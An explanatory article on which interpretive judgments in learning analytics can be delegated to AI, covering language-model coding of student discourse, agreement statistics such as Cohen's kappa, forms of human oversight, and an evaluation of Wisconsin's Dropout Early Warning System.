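# Which interpretive judgments in learning analytics can be delegated to AI, and which need a human decision

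## What learning analytics interprets, and what it means to delegate it

Learning analytics is the practice of collecting, analysing, interpreting and communicating data about learners to improve learning and teaching. For example, universities, schools and training companies use records from online learning platforms to find out who is falling behind, or in which week of a course students stop taking part. Much of this data is trace data, meaning the logins, clicks, quiz answers and forum posts that the platform records as students use it.

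The field's first international conference, in 2011, defined learning analytics as the "measurement, collection, analysis and reporting of data about learners and their contexts", for the purpose of understanding and optimising learning. The definition did not mention interpretation. By 2025 authors and reviewers were struggling to agree on what belonged in the field's main journal and conference, so the Society for Learning Analytics Research (SoLAR) set up a task force to write a new definition. SoLAR's *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (2025) replaced measurement and reporting with "interpretation and communication". The task force's final report, *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (Manly, Divjak and colleagues, 2026), kept that wording after a year of use and another round of surveys. Neither report gives a reason for adding interpretation, so it would be unwise to read much into the choice,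 but the new definition does make saying what the data mean part of learning analytics, rather than something left to a teacher who later looks at a chart.

*The Learning Analytics Cycle* (Clow, 2012) sets out the field's standard picture of its work as four linked steps: learners, data, metrics and interventions. Learners generate data, which analysts or software turn into metrics, such as a dashboard or a list of "at risk" students. The metrics then drive an intervention that reaches learners again, such as a tutor contacting someone whom a model has put at very high risk of dropping out. Clow cared most about the intervention, since a project achieves little if it produces reports but never feeds them back into teaching. Interpretation is part of the intervention rather than a separate step, and happens when a person looks at the metric, forms an idea of what is going on and tries something.

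That was reasonable while the metrics were charts and lists, because somebody had to read them, although Clow also counts the "at risk" list as a metric, and that list already contains a judgment. The cycle is still in use, and Khosravi, Shibani and colleagues (2025) used it in *Generative AI and Learning Analytics* to sort a whole journal issue. *From Prediction to Stewardship* (2026), a conceptual article from Arizona State University, makes interpretation an explicit step. In its account, trace data from learner activity becomes indicators, people interpret the indicators through theories of learning, and teachers, advisers or institutions then act.

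### One student and six steps

Owen, a fictional student, is halfway through an online course. His logins have fallen from five a week to one, he has missed two quizzes, and he has written on the course forum, "I can't see the point of this."

An institution can do six different things with that record, and each asks more of the evidence than the one before.

| Step | What it yields for Owen | What it takes for granted |
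|---|---|---|
| Count | One login this week, two quizzes missed | A rule for what is a login and what is a missed quiz |
| Label | "Low activity"; the post is "frustrated" | A set of categories, and a way of telling them apart |
| Flag | "High risk of failing" | That Owen resembles past students, and a cut-off |
| Explain | "He has lost motivation" | That the cause left a mark in the records |
| Recommend | "Talk to him about why the course matters" | That the explanation is right and the remedy suits it |
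| Act | A tutor writes to him, or the platform does | Somebody's authority to do it |

Counting is a procedural task, meaning analytic work whose correct result someone can specify in advance. Two people who apply the same rule to the same log should reach the same number, and software will reach it faster. But someone has to write the rule, and the resulting count may misrepresent what a student did. If the phone app keeps Owen signed in, he may study every evening but record only one login a week. If a lecturer gave him an extension by email, the platform may show a late quiz as missed.

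Time spent on a task is harder to measure. *From Activity Traces To AI-Driven Decisions*, a trade article from eLearning Industry, gives the example of one event at 10:02 and the next at 10:17. The system records both timestamps but not what the learner did between them, so an analyst has to decide whether to count the gap as fifteen minutes of study. The article cites work by Kovanović and colleagues, who found that different ways of estimating time on task can change a study's findings. Even the counts therefore depend on an interpretation that a designer made earlier and that nobody can see on the dashboard.

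An exact count can also have more than one explanation. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) logged how many messages students in a university proof-writing course sent to an AI chatbot. Each additional 100 messages was associated with an exam score about three points lower. Heavy users may have been letting the chatbot do their thinking, or they may already have been struggling and looking for help. The researchers accounted for earlier marks and confidence in their analysis, but they still allow that the second explanation may partly explain the result. More generally, they write that interpreting an activity count requires both a theory of the behaviour and knowledge of how the course works.

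Labelling can be procedural or interpretive, and the two are easily confused. Labelling a student "inactive", defined as fewer than two logins in seven days, is procedural because it only requires a count. Labelling a student "frustrated" makes a claim about a construct, which is something a measure aims at but cannot observe directly. Owen's post could come from frustration, from boredom, or from reading a worked example closely and not seeing what one line of it is for. We can't tell which from the sentence alone, so the label is an interpretive judgment. An interpretive judgment is a claim about what the data mean for a learner, or about what should follow, that the data do not settle.

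A risk flag depends on a judgment about where to set the cut-off, even though it looks objective. Suppose a model trained on earlier students gives Owen a 62% chance of failing. He is "high risk" if the cut-off is 60%, but not if it is 70%. Comparing the estimate with the cut-off is mechanical, but choosing the cut-off means weighing how many students the tutors have time to see against how bad it is to overlook one. Data about Owen can't settle that. The flag also doesn't explain why he might fail. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) makes the same point about programming courses, where a model may identify a high-risk state from weak scores, repeated failures and few changes to the code without explaining why the learner is struggling.

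Explaining Owen's record takes more than following a procedure. He may think the course is pointless. He may have taken a job or fallen ill, or he may already know the material and plan to turn up for the exam. The record fits all of these explanations. A pattern like his is usually called disengagement, meaning a drop in effort or participation that an observer infers from behaviour. The word can lead people to treat the drop as a failing in the student. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research on procrastination in which low engagement and late work were strategic for some students, and even benefited them.

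The recommendation depends on the explanation. A talk about the value of the course won't help someone who has a new night shift. A recommendation also involves value judgments that the records don't contain, such as whether a university should keep contacting an adult who has decided to do the minimum. The action then affects Owen, and may be the only step he notices. Institutions can skip steps, and they often send reminder emails without first working out why a student was flagged. This takes little effort and is fairly harmless if the email is friendly.

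### What language models changed

Older systems mostly produced a count, a label or a flag, and a person supplied the explanation and the recommendation. A language model can take Owen's record and return, "Owen appears to have lost sight of the course's relevance; a short conversation about his goals may help him re-engage." That sentence contains a label, an explanation and a recommendation. It doesn't show which parts came from the log and which the model added, and it doesn't mention the night shift.

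*From Prediction to Stewardship* describes this as a compression of the chain. The system goes from traces to a polished explanation without showing the intermediate reasoning someone would need to check that explanation. The risk it identifies is that readers then mistake plausibility for validity. Developers are deliberately building in this compression. Pan (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trains one small model to produce the estimate, the decision and the explanation together.

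Deriyeva and Paassen (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, showed 12 university educators a student dashboard on its own, with explanations by human teachers, and with explanations by a language model. The educators clearly favoured the model's version. The panel was small, however, and a preference for an explanation is weak evidence that it is true.

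In *ClickSight*, Radmehr, Tran and colleagues (2026) measured clarity and correctness separately. They gave GPT-5 the click records of 365 students in two simulations, a virtual pharmacy and a chemistry lab, and asked it to describe how far each student had followed certain strategies, such as changing one variable at a time. Every write-up got full marks for clarity. Correctness, which the team checked against labels from hand-written rules, was about 0.96 in the pharmacy and between 0.78 and 0.82 in the chemistry lab, depending on the prompt. So roughly one judgment in five about the chemistry students was wrong, despite being clearly written. Some of the wrong judgments cited things the student really had done, so a teacher who checked the citations would have found them accurate. Another language model did the scoring, though the team had first compared it with two human experts on 30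 write-ups. These judgments were also easier to check than an explanation of why a student stopped logging in, for which no such rules exist.

The missing steps are at least partly a design choice. ClickSight makes the model pick out the relevant actions, comment on each, assign a level, and finally write prose. After the first stage, the model no longer receives the full record and works from the previous stage's output, so a reader can look at the same evidence. This doesn't reveal why the model weighed the evidence as it did. The staging also did little for accuracy. In the chemistry lab, the share of judgments that passed every test rose from about 0.70 to 0.74, and in the pharmacy there was no reliable difference. For strategies that depend on exact quantities, it helped more to have ordinary software do the counting and give the model the totals.

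Khosravi and colleagues highlight a finding from Misiejuk and colleagues' review of 41 studies that some analytics pipelines use AI output without validating it, including output that feeds dashboards or informs teaching decisions.

### Delegation and the people around it

Delegating a judgment means letting a system's output stand as the judgment, even if a person may later change it. Institutions have always delegated counting, and few would want to reverse that. *From Prediction to Stewardship* accepts that some delegation is desirable but sees a problem when the work becomes interpretive. A model that explains why a learner seems disengaged, or suggests what support a teacher should give, is taking part in pedagogical judgment. The article's governance question is which judgments people may delegate, how systems should represent uncertainty, and "when human oversight must remain primary".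 Human oversight means that a person has the authority and practical ability to understand, question, change or reject what the system produces.

Stating the uncertainty changes the interpretation of Owen's data from "he has lost motivation" to "his logins fell and one post sounds negative; we can't tell from these records whether he has lost motivation, is ill or has a new job". The longer version is less satisfying to read but much more useful to a tutor, because she can see from it what to ask him.

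"A human in the loop" can describe several very different forms of oversight. Suppose the question is whether to send Owen a message about his progress.

- A person decides. The system shows the tutor the counts, perhaps a flag, and she makes up her own mind about whether to write and what to say.
- A person approves each output. The system drafts the message, and nothing goes out until the tutor presses send.
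- A person monitors and can intervene. The system sends messages by itself while the tutor watches a log, where she can stop one or follow it with a correction.
- No person is involved. The message goes out, and if it was a mistake the institution learns of it from Owen or not at all.

Borchers and colleagues suggest telling these arrangements apart by asking who can initiate a decision, who can veto it and who can override it. The tutor who decides can initiate. The tutor who approves has a veto, but the system has already chosen the subject and the wording. The tutor who monitors can only override, and only if she is watching at the time. On the definition above, monitoring is delegation, even though she can override. Approval can turn into delegation too, if she has too many drafts to consider each one carefully. An institution can also choose a different arrangement for each step, such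 as letting software count unattended while a tutor decides whether to act.

People who argue for keeping a person there usually have one of three reasons in mind, and often switch between them.

One reason to have a person check the machine's work is that it may be wrong. It may misread the post, miscount the quizzes or give Owen a risk score that doesn't match the outcomes of similar students. This reason holds only to the extent that the checker catches mistakes. Whether they do is an empirical question, and people often accept a system's output when it is wrong.

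Another is that the records may lack what matters. If Owen's father is ill, even a flawless reading of the log will not reveal it. To help here, a person must know something that isn't in the log or be able to call and ask. A tutor who sees only the same dashboard as the model adds no new information, however conscientious she is.

The last is that someone must answer for the decision. Owen can ask why the university treated him as a failing student, and he is owed a reply from someone with the authority to give reasons and put things right. Borchers and colleagues show how easily a decision can be left without such a person. When a student follows a recommended path that later rules out a course or a career, the student, the model, the designer and the institution's rules have all contributed to the outcome.

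Only the first of these reasons necessarily weakens as models improve, since improvement largely means making fewer errors. The log contains nothing about Owen's father, so a better model working from the same log would still lack that information. The institution could collect more data or have the system ask Owen, but that would change the evidence as well as the model, and Owen may not want to tell software about his father. Accountability does not depend on accuracy, because Owen can fairly ask for reasons even when the decision was correct.

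*From Prediction to Stewardship* treats human oversight as part of what educational judgment is, rather than a temporary precaution until full automation becomes possible. In support, it notes that people who use generative AI for analytics still have to check the outputs and apply their own knowledge of the subject. Insofar as that is evidence about error, it supports the temporary view, in which people check only for as long as checking is necessary. The claim that oversight is permanent has to rest on what the records leave out and on who is accountable to Owen. How much those two reasons matter depends on the judgment, and they hardly matter for counting his missed quizzes.

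## Language models that label what students write and say

Researchers were labelling student writing long before language models could do it. In this work, called coding, someone reads each forum post or line of dialogue and assigns it a code, such as "confused" or "builds on a peer's idea". Coding by hand is slow. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) describes two researchers who took two weeks to produce a little over 500 labels for a collection of 22,821 maths tutoring sessions.

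A language model can code such a collection far faster than people can, and there is now more evidence on what happens when people delegate coding than there is for any other interpretive task. That evidence covers only words, not inferring emotion from faces or voices, which European law restricts. A label such as "confused" also doesn't explain what caused the confusion.

### From a codebook to a labelled collection

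Researchers first define the construct they want to label. "Confused" might cover only students who say they are lost, or also students whose reasoning has gone wrong without their noticing, and the choice affects which posts get the label. Researchers write the definition into a codebook, with examples and rules for borderline cases.

Cohn and colleagues used a codebook from Third Space Learning, a tutoring company where three of them work. The codebook sorts pupils' wrong answers into five kinds: uncertainty, using numbers from a different problem, choosing the wrong operation, a conceptual gap, and a slip in carrying out the right method. A sixth label covers cases where the transcript doesn't give enough information to tell. Coders go down the list and stop at the first label that fits, so a pupil who says "I don't know" because of a conceptual gap is labeled as uncertain. Choosing the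 order of the list therefore meant making an interpretive judgment about such pupils in advance.

Next, two or more people code the same sample separately, then discuss their disagreements until they agree on one set of labels. Cohn's two coders disagreed on 29 of 100 moments and needed about 90 minutes to settle them. The researchers then give the model the codebook, often with some worked examples and the preceding dialogue, and ask it for a label. They revise the prompt on one batch of posts and test it on another, because a prompt tuned to particular posts will do better on those posts than on new ones. Cohn's team revised its prompt about ten times on 330 moments before testing it on the 100.

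If the model's labels for a sample of posts match the labels people agreed on closely enough, the model codes the remaining posts, and nobody reads most of them. People do a good deal of interpreting when they write the codebook and label the sample, but they delegate the judgment for all the remaining posts to the model.

Some teams skip the comparison. In the review cited earlier, *Mapping the Landscape of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Learning Analytics*, Misiejuk, López-Pernas and colleagues (2025) counted seven studies up to July 2024 that coded discourse automatically. Two didn't evaluate the labels. One coded nursing students' talk in a simulation and used the results to build a dashboard. The other coded forum posts, grouped students by their patterns and gave each group its own feedback. Seven studies are too few to estimate how often this happens across the field, and the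 review doesn't give a rate.

### What kappa adds to a percentage

Suppose a person and a model each label 200 forum posts from Owen's course.

| | Model: "confused" | Model: "not confused" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: "confused" | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Person: "not confused" | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The model and the person agree on 170 posts, or 85%. But high agreement is easy to reach when a label is rare. A program that labelled every post "not confused" would also agree with the person on 170 posts.

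Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the person and the model would agree if each assigned "confused" labels at random but kept to their own rate. The person labels 15% of the posts "confused" and the model 20%. By chance, both would choose "confused" for 3% of posts (0.15 × 0.20) and "not confused" for 68% (0.85 × 0.80), a total of 71%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, compared with zero for the program that never labels a post "confused".

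Researchers conventionally call a kappa of 0.48 moderate agreement. Many in education look for 0.70 before they rely on a set of labels, although Cohn and colleagues warn against using that figure as a universal threshold. Kappa also doesn't show which kind of error the model makes more often. Here the model missed 10 of the 30 posts that the person marked "confused", and the person did not mark 20 of the 40 posts that the model labeled "confused". The second figure would matter a great deal to a tutor who contacts every student whose post gets that label.

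### GPT-4 in 2024

Liu, Zambrano and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Coding with GPT-4*, tested a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, which is now several generations old. They gave it 990 lines spoken by tutors in online algebra lessons, 200 observations that young people typed while exploring imaginary planets in Minecraft, and the changes that beginner programmers made between submissions. The model was given a definition of each of the 34 constructs across the three datasets and answered 1 if the construct was present or 0 if it was not. The researchers compared prompts that contained only the definition with prompts that added examples and, where it made sense, the surrounding dialogue.

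By the paper's count, the model reached a kappa of at least 0.70 on 25 of the 34 constructs with at least one of the methods, though its tables show 24. Both figures slightly overstate the model's performance because they use the best method for each construct, picked after the results were known, while anyone coding new data has to choose a method beforehand. No method was best for every construct. Examples raised kappa for "direct instruction" from 0.11 to 0.79 but lowered it for "greetings" from 0.79 to 0.50, partly because one example contained "All right, fellas" and the model then labeled "All right, let's look at number one" as a greeting.

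All ten Minecraft constructs passed. Several of them, such as whether the player asked a question or typed nonsense, need little interpretation. Among the tutors' lines, "feedback" failed with every prompt and never got above 0.27. The model labeled every "Perfect" as feedback, even when the tutor had used it as filler. In the programming data, the model also did badly at identifying changes inside the body of a function, with a kappa of 0.10, compared with 0.79 between the two human coders. It failed there because the researchers had given it only the changed lines, which often didn't show where in the program they belonged.

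Liu, Zambrano and colleagues conclude that constructs people struggle to agree on are mostly hard for GPT-4 too, though there were exceptions in both directions. For "guided practice", agreement between the two human coders was only 0.35 before they discussed it, but GPT-4's agreement with their final labels was 0.86 when it was given examples and context.

### Are the hard constructs still hard?

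Newer models agreed with people more than older ones did in the only study here that compared them on the same material. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five models and three trained people apply 72 codes to 2,560 teachers' messages from an AI platform. Since a message could have several codes, they measured agreement as the number of codes both coders assigned, divided by the number that either assigned. GPT-4o averaged 0.23 against the human coders and the newer GPT-5.5 averaged 0.33, while two people averaged 0.52 with each other. Models did well on codes that could be recognised from the wording, such as "grading", and badly on codes that depended on what the teacher was trying to do. Because the messages came from teachers, the results bear on how well models code rather than on judgments about learners.

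*From Tool to Teammate* (2026) reports the most favourable result. It tested coding agents, which are language models that can carry out a task over many steps and revise their own work. In labelling educational dialogue, the agents from OpenAI and Google reached an overall kappa of 0.93 and Anthropic's reached 0.91, compared with 0.89 between two people. Each cost seven or eight dollars. In labelling a speaker's intent, two of the agents scored above the human figure of 0.78 and one scored below it. These scores are for each agent's best version, and further revision could make an agent worse, so a cautious user would check the best version on new dialogue.

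Labeling classroom teaching moves looks much less promising. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025), by Vanacore and Kizilcec, Claude Opus 4.5 working without examples had a kappa of 0.64 for "restating", where a teacher repeats what a student said, but only 0.13 for "keep together". For "press for reasoning", the model caught 96% of the real cases but was wrong four out of five times it applied the label. Adding one example barely changed any of these figures.

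Cohn and colleagues gave models the task closest to judging a learner, which was to label why a pupil got something wrong. Agreement with the settled human labels was 0.52 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.60 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.56 for Claude Opus 5, and 0.59 in a further run with Gemini 3.6 Flash on its highest reasoning setting. The team deliberately chose many difficult cases, so the models might score higher on ordinary tutoring. Even so, models still have difficulty labelling what a listener has to infer. Two years of better models and careful prompting have helped much more with labelling what a speaker says openly.

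### What agreement leaves open

Cohn's two human coders agreed at only 0.59 before they discussed their labels. The models passed the usual test, which is whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. The models also agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, which a developer without human labels could easily have taken as proof of quality.

The models mostly shared one mistake, which was diagnosing a conceptual gap when the human coders had not. This was their most common error for every other category, and they made it in 35% of the moments where the coders had found too little evidence for any diagnosis. In one case, a pupil got two division steps right before the recording became unclear, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap. A majority vote among the models scored 0.57, worse than the best single model. Voting removes errors that models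 make independently, but these models tended to make the same error.

Human coders may also be wrong. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues showed an education researcher with teaching experience pairs of code sets for the same message, without revealing who or what had produced them. When the expert preferred one set in a pair that had one human and one model set, it was the human's in 51.5% of cases and the model's in 48.5%. For a few codes, the expert preferred the model's coding even though the three human coders agreed fairly well with one another, apparently because all three had applied the code too narrowly. These results give some reason to doubt human consensus as a gold standard, but they come from one expert and often fewer than twenty disputed cases per code, which is too little evidence to justify replacing that consensus with a model's codes.

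Students can also check the labels. In *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), researchers recorded students doing maths in groups where at least one member spoke Spanish at home. Current and former educators coded 41,196 utterances, and GPT-5.1 labelled further transcripts. The team then asked students to check the labels, and revised the definitions and human annotations before running the model again. A speaker may know that a remark was a joke or a half-translated idea when neither a teacher nor a model could identify it as such.

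An overall kappa also can't show whether errors are spread evenly across students. In the invented example, kappa is 0.48 whether the 20 unsupported "confused" labels are spread across the course or are all on the 50 posts by students writing in their second language. There is little published evidence on this. Misiejuk and colleagues mention one scoring study (Yang and colleagues, 2021) in which an older language model marked low-performing students more accurately than high-performing ones.

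How much labelling errors matter depends on how people use the labels. A researcher who wants to know whether confusion rises after week four can use a model that over-labels, provided it does so to about the same degree each week. Owen's tutor has only one post with one label, so she can't average out errors, and in the example that label is no more likely to be right than wrong. If the label only prompts her to read the post, it does little harm. If the platform uses it to move Owen to remedial exercises, he may spend a week relearning what he already knew. One of the three teachers and tutors whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed feared that pupils repeatedly corrected for the wrong thing would decide they were bad at maths.

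Small labelling errors can also add up when software combines many labels into one judgment. Khosravi and colleagues describe work by Henkel and colleagues on marking open maths answers, where a language model raised marking accuracy from 96% to 97%. The share of students whose mastery the system misjudged fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. This is a good argument for delegating the marking, because the answers are fairly easy to check. It also suggests that a few percentage points of error could do a lot of damage when the construct is vaguer.

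### Safeguards for the workflow

A kappa applies only to the prompt and model that were tested. Cohn and colleagues therefore froze the codebook, the prompt and its 17 examples before the final test. The human coders settled their disagreements without seeing the models' labels. If an institution later rewords the prompt or changes the model, it needs to compare the model's labels with human labels again.

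Someone has to keep a log to notice such a change. *From Prediction to Stewardship* cites a call for researchers to record prompts and model parameters. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues record these, along with model identifiers and access dates where they had them. They also ran four models twice under identical conditions. The most consistent model gave exactly the same codes for 99% of messages and the least consistent for 71%, so a log can show what produced a label, but researchers may still be unable to reproduce it.

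A model should be able to decline to label a moment, but giving it that option isn't enough. Cohn's models declined on 9% or 10% of moments, while the people declined on 21%. Sending low-confidence labels to a person works better with some models than others. Claude Opus 4.8's labels matched human ones 17% of the time when its stated confidence was lowest and 83% when it was highest, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence carried little information except at the very top.

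Teams should also keep the data they exclude. Cohn and colleagues discarded 1,146 of 5,000 moments, mainly because software had confused the speakers or picked out the wrong part of the transcript. If that happens more often to quiet children or those with unfamiliar accents, the remaining data will underrepresent them, and keeping the discarded moments lets someone check for this. Teams should keep the labels that a teacher overruled too, because they are the best available record of where the model goes wrong.

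Checking for uneven errors means measuring agreement separately for each group of students, which takes far more hand-coding than most teams do. Liu, Zambrano and colleagues list the gender and race of their 76 Minecraft players but report kappa only for the whole set. With 200 coded observations, they could hardly have reported it by group. Twelve of the players were Black, so if everyone had posted equally often, about 30 of the observations would be theirs, and a construct that occurs in 6% of observations would appear among them about twice. An institution that wants to check agreement by group has to sample extra posts from the smaller groups.

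Whichever checks are used, it makes more sense to decide what to delegate code by code than for coding as a whole. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues used both agreement and the expert's preferences to sort their codes. They judged six suitable for automation, two of those with light review, and reserved 15 for people. One of the 15 was "tiered scaffolding", where the expert backed 86% of the disputed human labels and 27% of the models'. A different codebook or model would need its own list.

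## Wisconsin: showing schools which pupils may drop out

An early-warning system is software that estimates which students are likely to fail or leave. Its risk flags are easier to check than labels on what students say, because anyone who keeps the records can see a few years later whether a pupil finished school on time, but nobody can establish for certain whether she was confused on a particular afternoon. Wisconsin has such records because its Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023.

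About nine in ten pupils in Wisconsin graduate on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for white pupils and 75% for Black pupils. The state education department first tried to close that gap by asking for $20 million in 2011 to send resources directly to struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. The governor cut nearly $800 million of school funding, including that money, and the department began piloting its dropout prediction software, DEWS, the next year.

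DEWS did only one of the six steps in Owen's case, flagging pupils. It showed a school which pupils to look at first, and the school had to work out why they were at risk and what to do.

### From a record to a colour

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes a score from 0 to 100 for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15. The score estimates the pupil's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. It uses the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school or district, and state test results in English and maths. The page also mentions the pupil's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes".

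Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) obtained the data and models from the state and give a fuller list of the inputs in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. DEWS used over 40, including race, gender, disability, whether the family's income qualified the pupil for free or cheaper school lunches, and the make-up of the pupil's year group. The department trained a new model each year for each grade, using the five latest cohorts whose outcomes it knew. It therefore trained the 2020–21 eighth-grade model on data from children who had been in eighth grade five to nine years earlier.

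The department then turned the score into a colour by comparing it with a cut-off of 78.5. The score's margin of error was about three points for the vast majority of pupils.

| Label | Rule | Scores, if the margin is 3 | Share of pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (green) | Score minus margin is above 78.5 | Above 81.5 | About 83% |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | The range around the score includes 78.5 | 75.5 to 81.5 | About 6% |
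| High risk (red) | Score plus margin is below 78.5 | Below 75.5 | About 11% |

Yellow therefore meant that the model couldn't place the pupil on either side of the line with confidence. The margins grew when the state added a new exam to the calculation for the preliminary 2016–17 scores. As a result, more pupils were yellow and fewer were red or green, and a pupil's colour could change that year even if the pupil had done nothing differently.

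The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction chose the cut-off of 78.5 early on to get a suitable number of pupils into each category, and told schools they could use a different one. The score had no legal force, and the department noted that it was separate from the legal definition of "children at risk". In Nevada, by contrast, a score decides which pupils count as at risk.

### What schools did with the list

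Schools received the colours twice a year through an online dashboard. The main users were high-school counsellors, who used the list to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended, but didn't require, that schools act immediately on red pupils and then turn to yellow ones. It called the score a "starting point for inquiry" and asked schools to combine it with newer, local information.

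About two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, but a login doesn't show that anyone acted on the list. In an informal survey by The Markup, a technology news outlet, 38% of the 80 districts that replied said they used the predictions. Larger districts logged in more often. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that teachers in small rural districts already know their pupils and have less use for a score.

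Staff told The Markup that they had received little training in how the system made its predictions. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" said Sara Croney, a district superintendent. The state's guide for schools didn't mention that the inputs included race, gender and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches. A counsellor who doesn't know that the system uses race can't judge whether race has distorted a pupil's score, so she is badly placed to catch the system's errors, even if she has the authority to overrule it.

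Because schools decided how to respond to the predictions, some also used them for purposes that are hard to connect with graduation. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A prediction about whether a child will finish school four or more years later doesn't establish that the child is disruptive now.

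### How often was a red label wrong?

Perdomo and colleagues followed four cohorts of eighth-graders, about 215,000 pupils in all. Nearly 97% of those labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow and fewer than 70% of those labelled red. The researchers concluded that DEWS sorted pupils accurately by risk.

In April 2023 The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil wouldn't graduate on time. Pupils labelled red were about three times as likely as the average pupil not to graduate on time, so the label indicated higher risk, but most of them still graduated. The state's own rule allowed a pupil to be labelled red with an estimated 75% chance of graduating. It was therefore always a mistake to read red as a forecast that a pupil wouldn't graduate, though a list headed "dropout" with a child's name in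 red makes that mistake easy.

The ranking also missed many pupils. Of every 1,000, about 110 were labelled red, 60 yellow and 830 green. At least 33 of the red pupils didn't graduate on time, nor did about 10 of the yellow and 25 of the green. By these rough counts, a school that looked only at red names would have missed about half of the pupils who didn't graduate on time, and over a third of those pupils were labelled green. The counts add up to fewer non-graduates than the statewide rate implies.

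The area under the curve, or AUC, is a standard measure of ranking. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen graduate better than a randomly chosen non-graduate, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. DEWS got 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 its builder had estimated in *Of Needles and Haystacks*.

The scores were less reliable as probabilities. The department told schools that a pupil with a score of 60 resembled earlier pupils of whom 60% had graduated on time. But pupils graduated more often than their scores implied, and the error was larger for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35 and non-white pupils had scores closer to 60. A school that worked upwards from the lowest score would reach these white pupils before the non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

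The Markup found a racial gap that seems to run the other way. It reported that DEWS was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions weren't fair. The two gaps can both exist because there are two common ways to measure false alarms.

Suppose one group of 1,000 pupils has 300 red labels and 800 graduates, 195 of whom had a red label. Another group of 1,000 has 50 red labels and 950 graduates, 38 of whom had a red label. A red label is wrong 65% of the time in the first group and 76% of the time in the second, so it is slightly more reliable in the first. But 24% of the first group's graduates had a red label, against 4% of the second's, so a pupil who will graduate is six times as likely to be wrongly labelled in the first group. If The Markup's gap is in the share of graduates who had a red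 label, it doesn't conflict with the finding about scores, and a school using the list could both stigmatise Black pupils more often and put them further down the queue for help.

### Did a red label help anyone graduate?

A useful warning should help prevent the dropout it predicts. If pupils labelled red get tutoring or counselling and it works, more of them should graduate than if they had been labelled yellow. Comparing the graduation rates of red and yellow pupils can't show this, because red pupils were at higher risk to begin with.

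Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-off to get around that problem. A pupil whose score plus margin comes to 78.4 is red and one at 78.6 is yellow, though they barely differ. Any benefit of being labelled red should therefore appear as a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off. The researchers took pupils within one point of the cut-off, fitted a trend to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the two trends at 78.5. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It depends on the pupils on each side being alike, and they were alike in attendance, race, family income and several other respects.

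| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow to red, within 1 point of the line | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Yellow to red, within 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to +7.3 |
| Yellow to red, within half a point | 952 | +5.7 points | −4.0 to +15.5 |
| Green to yellow, within 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

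All four estimates are positive, but none is clearly different from zero. The main estimate of five points would be a large effect if it were real, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But with so few pupils near the line, the study could only have distinguished an effect of around seven points or more from zero. It would easily miss a benefit of two or three points, which many schools would be glad to have.

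The Markup, which saw these findings before publication, reported that DEWS had had no effect on graduation for pupils it labelled high risk. In the September 2023 revision and the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues write more cautiously that DEWS "may have caused a single-digit percentage increase in graduation rates", though the analysis can't reliably rule out no benefit at all. The later wording fits the numbers better, because a wide interval that includes zero leaves the effect uncertain, even though people often report it as a finding of no effect.

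The design also can't settle whether Wisconsin should have had DEWS. It compares a red label with a yellow one only for pupils close to the line, so it can't show what happened to a pupil with a score of 40. It doesn't compare schools that had the list with schools that didn't. If a counsellor helped red and yellow pupils alike, the list could have done some good without producing any jump at 78.5.

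### Flagging schools instead of pupils

The researchers then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about a pupil's school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils whose records they had kept out of training, and looked at the 11% each model rated as highest risk.

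Of the pupils the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-and-district model picked. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that where a child goes to school reveals most of what the model can learn about her chances of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of all pupils who left without a diploma.

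Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference between 61% and 68% doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. Suppose support raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, unless the pupil was almost certain to graduate anyway. Giving it to 1,000 pupils from either group would then produce 50 extra graduates. The school-based approach is also simpler to explain, requires less data about children, and allows remedies that flagging individual pupils doesn't, such as smaller classes.

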